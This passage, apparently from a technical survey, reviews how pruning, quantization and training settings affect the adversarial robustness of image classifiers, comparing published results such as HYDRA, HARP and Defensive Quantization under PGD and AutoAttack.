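Adversarial training works better with large networks because a robust decision boundary is more complicated than an ordinary one. But phones, cameras and cars have limited memory and power. Developers can train a smaller network on more images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, or train a large network and then compress it.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving an irregular pattern that allows only a small speedup on ordinary processors. Structured pruning removes whole filters, each of which produces one channel, and leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any processor. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 32, by rounding it to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. Most schemes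 also round the activations.

WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights, which take up 146 MB at 32 bits and 36.5 MB at 8 bits. Unstructured pruning to 90% sparsity leaves 3.65 million weights. At 32 bits these need 14.6 MB, plus 4.6 MB for a map that uses one bit per original weight to mark which ones remain. Storing the remaining weights at 8 bits reduces the total to about 8 MB, an eighteenth of the original size.

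### Pruning during adversarial training

For ordinary training, earlier work had found that a small network trained from scratch does as well as one pruned to the same shape. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, tested whether this also holds under adversarial training. They pruned during training with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps the weights θ, a copy z that obeys the size limit, and a running total u of the differences between the two. For filter pruning it repeats three steps:

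1. Attack the batch with PGD, then update θ to lower the adversarial loss plus (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ is a constant. The second term pulls the weights towards the pruned copy.
2. Set z to θ + u, keep the filters with the largest norms in each layer and set the rest to zero.
3. Add θ − z to u, so that the pull gets stronger wherever the weights and the copy still disagree.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD for versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The full-width network reached 82.7% and 49.3%.

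| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Trained from scratch (%) | Pruned from full width (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 1/8 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
| 1/4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 1/2 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

Pruning gave better results at every width, but it raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Ye and colleagues concluded that a small network trained from scratch cannot be both accurate and robust, which is too strong for these results. They also chose which epoch to report by its loss on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

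On MNIST the difference was much larger. Ye and colleagues' smallest network had the same shape as one that collapsed to a constant prediction in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and it also collapsed when trained from scratch. But when Ye and colleagues pruned a network eight times as wide down to this shape, the pruned network reached 97.3% clean accuracy and 92.2% under PGD. A network of this size can therefore solve the task, so the collapse was caused by training rather than a lack of capacity.

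This result also weakens one piece of evidence for the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke cited the jump in robust accuracy on MNIST at roughly 200,000 parameters as support, but the pruned network has only about 13,000, judging by its layer sizes. The jump seems to mark the size at which PGD training starts to work from random weights. The theorem is unaffected because it concerns models that fit noisy training labels.

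Changing the initial weights did little to keep the smallest network from collapsing. Ye and colleagues tried seven initialization methods with ten random seeds each. Only two combinations of optimizer and initialization avoided the collapse, each in one run out of ten, and both performed far worse than the pruned network. Giving the small network part of a large network's initial weights also failed at this size. The proposed explanation is that extra parameters help training get past a saddle point (a flat spot in the loss that is not a minimum) where small networks stall.

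### Learning which weights to remove

The usual rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. This assumes that small weights matter least, and Ye and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than ordinary ones. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the adversarial loss choose the weights instead:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score. The starting score is the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer, times a constant for that layer.
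3. Freeze the weights and train the scores for 20 epochs on the adversarial loss. The forward pass uses only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, but the backward pass updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can return.
4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores and train the others adversarially for another 100 epochs.

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 50-step PGD for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The full network, trained with extra unlabeled images, reached 82.7% and 51.9%.

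| Method | 90% sparsity (%) | 95% sparsity (%) | 99% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Remove the smallest weights | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 75.3 / 44.9 | 72.4 / 42.1 | 66.3 / 36.5 |
| Compact network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA's advantage over removing the smallest weights grew from 1.8 points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%. Most of this advantage depends on the starting scores. With random scores, 20 epochs were not enough to find a good selection of weights, and the result at 90% and 95% sparsity was worse than removing the smallest weights.

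Clean and robust accuracy fell by similar amounts, about 2 points each at 90% sparsity and 10 at 99%. Larger networks lost less. At 90%, WRN-28-10 lost 0.3 points under PGD, while WRN-28-4 lost 1.4 or 2.0 (the paper gives both figures). The losses were much greater on ImageNet. ResNet-50 fell from 60.2% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy to 47.1% and 21.4% at 95% sparsity, and to 31.5% and 13.0% at 99%. This fits Xie and Yuille's finding that even much deeper networks underfit adversarial images on ImageNet, which leaves few weights that can be pruned without losing accuracy.

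Removing half of VGG-16's filters with HYDRA cut accuracy under PGD from 51% to 38.0%, a bigger loss than removing 99% of its individual weights. Halving the width of ResNet-18 with ADMM reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points. HYDRA's learned scores may therefore work poorly for choosing filters, although the difference between the networks could also explain the gap.

### Robust subnetworks in networks without robust training

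Sehwag and colleagues also applied the score search to a VGG-16 that had received only ordinary training and had 0% accuracy under PGD. They removed half of its weights without changing the rest. The resulting subnetwork had 43.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.9% for the adversarially trained network.

*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports that networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks at least as robust as adversarially trained networks of similar size. The search for these subnetworks is a form of adversarial training, since it uses gradient descent on adversarial images to choose which weights to keep, without changing their values. The result therefore does not show that adversarial training is dispensable, a possibility the paper raises.

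The result has also been hard to reproduce. For *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) ran the published code on CIFAR-10 and got results about 15 points below the original figures. Their ResNet-18 subnetwork at 90% sparsity had 60.9% clean accuracy and only 14.3% under AutoAttack. They invited the original team to submit its own weights. Accuracy was much higher on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the untrained VGG-16 subnetworks reached 41% to 44% under AutoAttack, close to HYDRA's results with trained weights.

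### Published pruning methods under one protocol

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that 17 had never been tested with AutoAttack. They re-ran the 11 methods with usable code on the same networks and datasets, producing 168 models. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for some of the unstructured methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The full network's figures differ between methods because each method starts from its own adversarial training. A dash means there is no separate full network or the benchmark gives no figure.

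| Method | Full network (%) | 90% sparsity (%) | 95% sparsity (%) | 99% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.4 / 45.4 | 83.4 / 45.7 | 83.1 / 45.5 |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.7 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 46.1 | 75.4 / 42.0 |
| HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 43.3 | 76.2 / 42.5 | 72.2 / 38.8 |
| ADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 80.5 / 43.7 | 79.3 / 42.6 | 71.2 / 37.2 |
| PwoA | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.3 / 45.4 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 76.3 / 29.0 |
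| Smallest weights, sparsity set per layer | – | – / 42.2 | – / 39.9 | – / 37.0 |
| Smallest weights, equal sparsity | – | – / 39.7 | – / 37.6 | – / 30.0 |

HYDRA consistently outperformed the simplest pruning rule, by 3.7 to 8.8 points on ResNet-18 and by at least 8 on VGG-16. On ResNet-18, however, its lead shrank to 1.2 to 2.5 points when the simple rule could remove a different share of weights from each layer, a change that needs no extra training. HYDRA's lead over ADMM was less consistent. It was about 4 points on VGG-16, but the two methods were almost level on ResNet-18 at 90% and 95% sparsity.

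HARP and FlyingBird did best, which Piras and colleagues attribute to how both methods tune each layer's sparsity. HARP learns how much of each layer to remove and which weights to cut. FlyingBird removes and regrows weights throughout a single adversarial training run.

HARP lost about 4 points of robust accuracy at every sparsity and gained about 2 points of clean accuracy. The loss should have grown between 90% and 99% sparsity if it came from having too few weights, so the fine-tuning probably shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy instead. At 99% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 keeps about 112,000 weights. The one-eighth-width ResNet that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch has about 175,000 but reached only 71.2% clean accuracy and 42.5% under the weaker PGD attack. The recipes differ, but HARP's 12-point lead in clean accuracy with fewer weights is good evidence that pruning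 is worthwhile at this size.

PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust original, without using adversarial examples. This worked well at 90% sparsity but poorly at 99%, where robust accuracy was 1 point below that of the simplest rule.

The PGD figures in the original papers were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the AutoAttack results at the same or similar sparsity. An unpruned ResNet-18 tested by Gonçalves and colleagues also showed a gap of nearly 5 points between the two attacks, so these differences do not imply that pruning masks gradients.

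The ranking also changes with the perturbation budget. At 8/255 FlyingBird was usually the most robust of the top three methods, but HARP was ahead at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 pruned with HARP had 23.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity and 12.6% at 99%, about 2 points above HYDRA in both cases.

Structured pruning usually reduced accuracy more than unstructured pruning. HARP's ResNet-18 had 77.9% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy with 90% of its filters removed. TwinRep, which trains each weight as the product of two numbers, was an exception, reaching 78.4% and 44.3% at the same sparsity, slightly better than its unstructured version. This result is more useful to a developer without special hardware than the higher accuracies from unstructured pruning.

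None of the 168 models was a transformer. *S2AP* (2025) extends adversarial pruning to a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and claims to be the first to do so. Like HYDRA, it trains scores, but it looks for scores that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. It reports higher robust accuracy than the original methods at every sparsity on CIFAR-10. For HYDRA and HARP, it also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, so a better choice of which weights to prune may not account for all of the gain.

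### How rounding can enlarge a perturbation

Rounding can remove small perturbations or amplify them. Suppose a layer's activations range from 0 to 6 and the network stores them in 2 bits, which allows only the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. If an attack moves an activation from 2.2 to 2.4, both values round to 2 and the change disappears. If it moves an activation from 2.9 to 3.1, the rounded value goes from 2 to 4, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 2.

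*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) compared the first-layer activations of a wide residual network on clean and attacked images, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding brought the clean and attacked activations closer together when the perturbation was below about 3/255 and pushed them further apart above that. Since perturbations grow from layer to layer, even a small one eventually becomes large enough for rounding to increase it.

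Quantizing activations can make a network less robust with little change in its clean accuracy, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy would miss the loss. In one experiment, a WRN-28-10 was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked with a single gradient step at 8/255. With 5-bit activations, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% to 30.2%. With 4-bit activations, accuracy under attack was 19.0%.

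Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1 so that perturbations stay small enough for rounding to remove them. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = CE + (λ/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers' weight matrices W, and I is the identity matrix. When WᵀW = I, every singular value of W is 1, so the layer cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. A residual block can still enlarge it because the block adds its input to its output, so Lin and colleagues replaced this addition with a weighted average.

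With the strongest penalty, clean accuracy stayed above 95% at every precision, including 1 bit, where the unpenalized network reached 42.0%. Accuracy under the one-step attack was 50% to 52% at 1 to 5 bits and 49.1% at full precision, but accuracy under a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness. Under PGD at 8/255, the ordinarily trained network had 1% accuracy without Defensive Quantization and 4% with it.

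Combined with PGD training, Defensive Quantization at 1 bit raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.5%. Both robust figures are too high because the test attack took only ten steps of 1/255 and could not cross the full range of 16/255 from every starting point. To check for gradient masking, Lin and colleagues also tested images transferred from another network and reported consistent gains. Their CIFAR-10 results show these gains for adversarially trained networks, but with ordinary training, accuracy on transferred PGD images at 8/255 fell from 64% to 50%.

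### Low precision and gradient masking

A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A heavily quantized network can therefore mask its gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out, in a discussion of small devices, that an attacker can get around this by making adversarial images against a full-precision copy of the network.

The usual fix is a straight-through estimator, which gives rounding a slope of 1 on the backward pass and also makes it possible to train quantized networks. It does not help if another part of the quantizer masks the gradient. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 using 2-bit activations, limiting their range with either tanh or ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6).

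| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD with full access (%) | PGD transferred from VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

An earlier paper presented the tanh version as a defence. It appears to gain 20 points, but the attack with full access was less successful than the transferred one, which is a sign of masked gradients. The ReLU6 version shows no such sign and is slightly less robust than the full-precision network. Quantizing activations to 2 bits thus lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on clean images, 1.6 points under PGD and 6.2 points under the transferred attack.

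Quantizing only the weights keeps the loss continuous in the input pixels, so it should not mask gradients. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) supports this, finding gradient masking when activations were quantized but no apparent robustness when only the weights were.

Some claims that low precision improves robustness come from ordinarily trained networks tested under very small perturbations. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023), a ResNet-18 with fewer bits was more robust than the full-precision network at small perturbation budgets, but worst-case robustness fell to 0 at medium and large ones.

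### Adversarially trained networks at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Sehwag and colleagues quantized their pruned networks to 8 bits, including those at 99% sparsity, and clean and robust accuracy each fell by less than 0.5 percentage points. Quantization shrinks the stored weights by another factor of four.

Quantizing to around 6 bits can apparently raise robust accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that a network with 6-bit weights and activations was 2.07 points more robust at 8/255 than the full-precision adversarially trained model. Rounding might act as a mild regularizer or weaken the attack, and either could explain a gain this small. In the same study, quantizing a robust network to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 12.11 points. This loss is much larger than the one Lin and colleagues measured at 2 bits, perhaps because they quantized only the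 activations and trained the network with rounding in place.

Adversarially trained networks also seem to lose accuracy faster than ordinary ones as weight precision falls. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) found this most clearly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every network in the comparison lost accuracy at 1 and 2 bits. Choosing quantization settings separately for each layer recovered much of the lost robustness, as choosing sparsity for each layer did for pruning.

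### Combined compression and compressive search

A single optimization can also combine pruning, quantization and adversarial training. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes an early framework that does this, Adversarially Trained Model Compression. Its results suggested a trade-off between robustness, accuracy and model size. Naive compression could lower robustness, but compression that took robustness into account could preserve both clean and robust accuracy.

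*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* shrinks a network's architecture instead of its individual weights. A policy network learns by reinforcement learning to compress a wide residual network, the teacher. For each stage it chooses what fraction of the depth and width to keep, whether to halve the resolution, and whether to use the block design of Huang, Lu and colleagues. Every candidate then trains adversarially and earns the reward

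C(2 − C) · (robust accuracy of the candidate / robust accuracy of the teacher)

with a penalty if it exceeds the compute budget. C appears to be the share of the teacher removed. A candidate that removes half the teacher and matches its accuracy would score 0.75, and one that removes three quarters and keeps 90% of the accuracy would score 0.84, so the reward accepts some loss of robustness in exchange for size. The accuracy comes from only 256 images, which implies a standard error of about 3 points per candidate.

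The policy trains for about 45 hours on a mixture of datasets, teachers and attacks, then adapts to a particular task in 3 to 10 hours. When the task was AutoAttack, it removed little from the network's first two stages and a lot from the last. This agrees with the layout studies, which favoured a small last stage. The table gives the policy's CIFAR-10 results at two compute budgets.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
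|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (teacher) | 36.5 | 5.2 | 84.6 | 51.7 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 85.5 | 54.4 |
| Compressed by the search | 18.8 | 5.0 | 86.3 | 57.7 |
| WRN-70-16 (teacher) | 267 | 38.8 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.1 | 56.3 |
| Compressed by the search | 129 | 35.8 | 89.2 | 60.0 |

These gains of more than 3 points over RobustResNet are doubtful because the study describes a transfer attack on the compressed network: it generated the adversarial test images against the teacher and then classified them with the compressed network. But its figures for the teachers and the RobustResNets match those that Huang, Lu and colleagues published for attacks on the networks themselves. The table may therefore compare a weak attack on the compressed networks with a strong one on the RobustResNets.

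Another result in the same study points to a problem with the attack. The smaller searched network's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 61.1% at a budget of 4/255 to 60.2% at 16/255. A working attack with four times the budget should reduce accuracy far more. The lower parameter counts are not in doubt, but the robustness of the compressed networks needs to be retested by running AutoAttack directly on each one.

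## What remains of architectural gains when training is matched

Two networks can differ in robust accuracy for reasons other than their design. They may have different parameter counts or use different amounts of compute per image. Their training may differ in length, data, optimizer, weight decay, stopping rule, random seed or amount of tuning, and the attacks may differ too.

The apparent gain from the A3 module was three times as large under PGD as under AutoAttack. Tuning the TRADES weight for the width of WRN-34-10 raised its accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points. The apparent lead of WRN-34-R roughly doubled when models were matched on parameters instead of compute.

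### Weight decay and other settings

Pang and colleagues listed the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, with 32 to 256 images per batch. To measure the effect of these settings, they trained networks for 110 epochs with 10-step PGD, changed one setting at a time and kept the weights with the best accuracy under PGD.

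| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-20, clean (%) | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 47.6 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 49.0 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 | 53.3 |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest increased robust accuracy by almost 6 points at either width. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples parameters and compute, added at most 1.2 points. Someone who compared a WRN-34-20 trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 to another team's WRN-34-10 trained with 0.0005 would conclude that extra width lowers robust accuracy by 3 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point, so a developer who tunes weight decay on clean images would miss the effect.

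A small weight decay makes a network learn faster and overfit sooner, but overfitting only partly explains its lower robustness. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate early, before overfitting began, networks with small weight decay reached the same clean accuracy as those with larger weight decay but were still less robust.

Other settings mattered less consistently. The table gives their effect on WRN-34-10, under AutoAttack unless it names PGD.

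| Change to the recipe | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| AdamW instead of SGD | −6.4 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128, same learning rate | −6.4 (PGD) |
| Batches of 512, learning rate four times as high | −1.1 (PGD) |
| Training attack that stops early on easily fooled images | −2.0 to −2.8 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2, which softens the target probabilities | +0.8 |
| Training attack with batch normalization in evaluation mode | −0.3 |

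AdamW was tested with only one learning rate, so its shortfall is probably overstated. Evaluation mode barely changed robustness in any of six architectures but raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

Weight decay also changed the ranking of published methods. The original TRADES network, a WRN-34-10 with a budget of 0.031, had 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, behind a 2020 method with 53.3%. Pang and colleagues retrained it with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, and it averaged 54.3%. At 8/255, a retrained WRN-34-20 reached 54.4% and beat all four competing methods on their list, the best of which had 53.7%. Those methods kept their original training settings, so they might also improve with retraining.

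The results for the retrained WRN-34-10 are averages over five runs with different seeds. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031. If 0.24 is typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.34 points, so a lead of up to about 0.7 points could easily come from the seed alone.

Under the common recipe, many architectures were almost equally robust. ResNet-18, SENet-18 (a ResNet with squeeze-and-excitation), GoogLeNet and DPN-26 reached between 48.5% and 48.7% robust accuracy. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, reached 51.6%. It scored 0.6 points lower than WRN-34-10 but has about a seventh as many parameters, which is good evidence for the dense design.

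But the training recipe matters as much as that design. Ou and colleagues list results in which the same DenseNet-121 reaches only 47.5%, and ResNet-18 reaches 43.2% instead of 48.5%.

### When training stops

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* measured how much the stopping rule affects accuracy under PGD. The table gives this accuracy for the best and final weights of each run.

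| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best weights (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network, whose accuracy varied widely near the end.

Much of the initial advantage of TRADES came from early stopping. Its code stopped training one epoch after the first learning rate cut, and accuracy under PGD fell to 49.4% in a run that continued to the end. With WRN-28-10 and the same 20-step attack, the plain min-max objective with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES.

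Choosing the best weights on the test images slightly inflates every result. Choosing them on 1,000 held-out training images avoids this and lowered a ResNet-18's result by only 0.2 points. Used alone, other remedies for overfitting, including stronger weight decay, MixUp and erasing patches of the image, did not beat early stopping. Making the network wider did not prevent robust overfitting, although the best accuracy kept rising with width.

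Training all models for the same number of epochs can be fair on one dataset but not on another. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 of 400 without generated images, whereas a short run underfitted with 20 million of them. A fixed number of epochs can also favour one architecture over another. For example, SiLU's lead over ReLU on CIFAR-100 disappeared with early stopping.

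### Many architectures under one protocol

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same schedule and augmentation, instead of collecting published results. Plain vision transformers were the most robust, and larger networks did better within most families. The convolutional networks WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same size and clean accuracy, but they scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255.

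All 49 networks received ordinary training, so their ranking is weak evidence about adversarial training. Tang and colleagues found that, among the networks they sampled from three supernets, those with a deeper last stage were more robust, whereas the adversarially trained networks of Huang, Wang and colleagues did best with a shallow one.

The shared recipe was also unfair to some architectures. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with it and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. Tang and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 6.5 points for ViT-B/16 and 18.5 for ResNet-50, but the transformer's low initial accuracy probably accounts for some of that difference. They also had to make an exception to matched training and use AdamW for transformers, which can fail to train with SGD. AdamW raised the accuracy of the small network MobileNetV3 under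 PGD from 11.4% to 21.6% but made ordinary ResNets less robust.

Tang and colleagues still conclude that fair comparisons need aligned training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, call the alignment the main limitation of that benchmark, because it leaves out the best-performing models. They adversarially trained four families on ImageNet at 4/255 with three attack steps, and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images:

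| Network | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 46.7 |
| ViT-B | 83 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 54.3 |
| Swin-S | 47 | 55.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | 84 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 187 | 62.3 |

Swin leads ConvNeXt by 0.5 to 2.2 points at equal size, but this lead may be due to chance because each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 images. Both families lead ResNet-152 by far more, though this gap partly reflects how the training recipe was tuned. Liu and colleagues searched for a good recipe on Swin and ViT networks, and note that some of the newer techniques do not suit ResNets.

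The search over training settings raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%. MixUp accounted for 5.2 of the 6.9 points, and RandAugment, label smoothing and weight averaging accounted for the rest. Moving from Swin-S to Swin-B, which is nearly twice as large, added only 1.7 points. Three ResNet-50s from different teams in the benchmark scored 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9%.

The best training recipe depends on the network. MixUp helped Swin-S a great deal but lowered the robustness of XCiT in experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues. Those experiments favoured a weight decay of 0.5, while Swin-S lost 1.7 points when Liu and colleagues raised its weight decay from 0 to 0.1. Warming up the perturbation budget made almost no difference to the convolutional networks that Pang and colleagues tested, but some transformers need it. The fairest protocol is probably to tune each network separately, with the same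 tuning budget for each, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

### Leaderboard standings

*VanillaBench* gives the standings on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues in July 2026:

| Track | Entries | With extra data | Leader | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 26 | WRN-94-16 + MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | – | WRN-70-16 + MeanSparse | 95.5 | 87.28 |
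| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 9 | WRN-70-16 + MeanSparse | 75.1 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 1 | Swin-L + MeanSparse | 78.8 | 62.12 |

*VanillaBench* does not group entries by architecture or post-processing. The first-place entries give a rough split by architecture, with three wide residual networks and one transformer, all using MeanSparse for post-processing. First place therefore goes to a combination of architecture, data, recipe and post-processing.

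The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, so it lacks the ViT-L/2 that Wu, Song and colleagues trained to 74.97% on CIFAR-10 in 2025. That transformer would rank between WRN-94-16 without MeanSparse (73.7%) and the same network with MeanSparse. On ImageNet, the leaderboard's top model is almost 9 points behind the 71.0% that Wang, Li and colleagues reported for a transformer trained on web images. Small differences between sources mean little. For example, Liu and colleagues measured 62.3% for a Swin-L without MeanSparse, slightly above the leaderboard's figure with MeanSparse, but they tested on their 1,000 images.

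### Gains compared side by side

The table lists one or two gains for each kind of change and marks which comparisons are matched. Gains are in points under AutoAttack unless the table names another attack.

| Change | Comparison | Gain | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block redesign, short recipe | Block of Huang, Lu and colleagues against the basic block, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 (Carlini–Wagner) | Yes |
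| Block redesign, strong recipe | Ra WRN-70-16 against WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 0.4 | Yes |
| Stage layout | WRN-34-R against WRN-46-14, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Activation, ImageNet | GELU against ReLU in ResNet-50 | 9.1 | Yes |
| Activation, CIFAR-10 | Softplus against ReLU in WRN-34-10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Family, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T against ViT-S, convolutional stems | 1.4 | Yes |
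| Family, CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 against Ra WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 1.1 | No: optimizer, TRADES weight and compute differ |
| Model size | WRN-34-20 against WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | Recipe only: four times the compute |
| Synthetic data | 80% generated images against none, ViT-B/2 | 16.6 (PGD) | Yes, apart from the data |
| Longer training | 10,000 epochs against 2,000, ViT-L/2 | 2.8 | Yes, apart from the length |

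When training is matched, the difference between two single runs can be judged against the variation between seeds, which is about 0.7 points. The gains from the redesigned block under the strong recipe, the stage layout at equal compute, and softplus on CIFAR-10 are smaller than this. The gains from the redesigned block under the short recipe and GELU on ImageNet are larger, as are ConvNeXt's lead over ViT-S and the gains from size, data and longer training. However, the 0.7-point estimate comes from one CIFAR-10 network, and ConvNeXt's lead is small enough that repeated runs on ImageNet could change that result.

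The spread is much larger when the recipes differ, at almost 6 points for weight decay and 8 for the stopping rule on CIFAR-10. Only the gains from GELU and synthetic data exceed that. The GELU gain depends on a weak baseline, since Bai and colleagues trained against a one-step attack and their ReLU network reached just 26.4%. Peng and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet-50 against a multi-step attack and reached 35.0%, close to the GELU network's 35.5%. So synthetic data is the only change in the table whose gain clearly exceeds the differences between recipes.

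A gain measured under matched training may also not carry over to another recipe. RobustResNet-A4's lead over WRN-70-16, for example, shrank from 3.5 points to 1.0 under a longer recipe.
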